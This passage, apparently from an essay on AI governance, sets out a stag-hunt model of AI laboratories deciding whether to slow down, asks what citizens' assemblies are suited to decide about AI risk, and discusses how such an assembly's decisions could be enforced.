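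Their argument depends on what kind of race the laboratories are in. Landemore and Tang compare it to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 5 to each of two laboratories, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A laboratory should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do the same. The laboratories don't have to be forced to slow down, but they need to trust each other. Landemore and Tang think an independent assembly might create that trust, but that evaluators engaged by the laboratories can't, because the laboratories also define the risks to look for.

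If racing while the other slows down were worth 6, however, each laboratory would do better by racing whatever the other did. Only a penalty, not trust, would then get them to slow down. Which case applies depends largely on how dangerous their leaders think AI is. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million will value the lead more than the shared slowdown.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that citizens' assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure or responding to an emergency. They seem better suited to deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable and in return for what, which is a question of values. McQuillan would probably want the public to decide more than this, since his people's councils would decide for themselves whether to accept a system.

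Enforcement is the larger difficulty. The governments of China and the United States are the two that could slow the race, and neither would have to obey an assembly that matched the world's population. Most of the members would also come from other countries. In an assembly of 1,000 people, about 170 would be from China and 40 from the United States.
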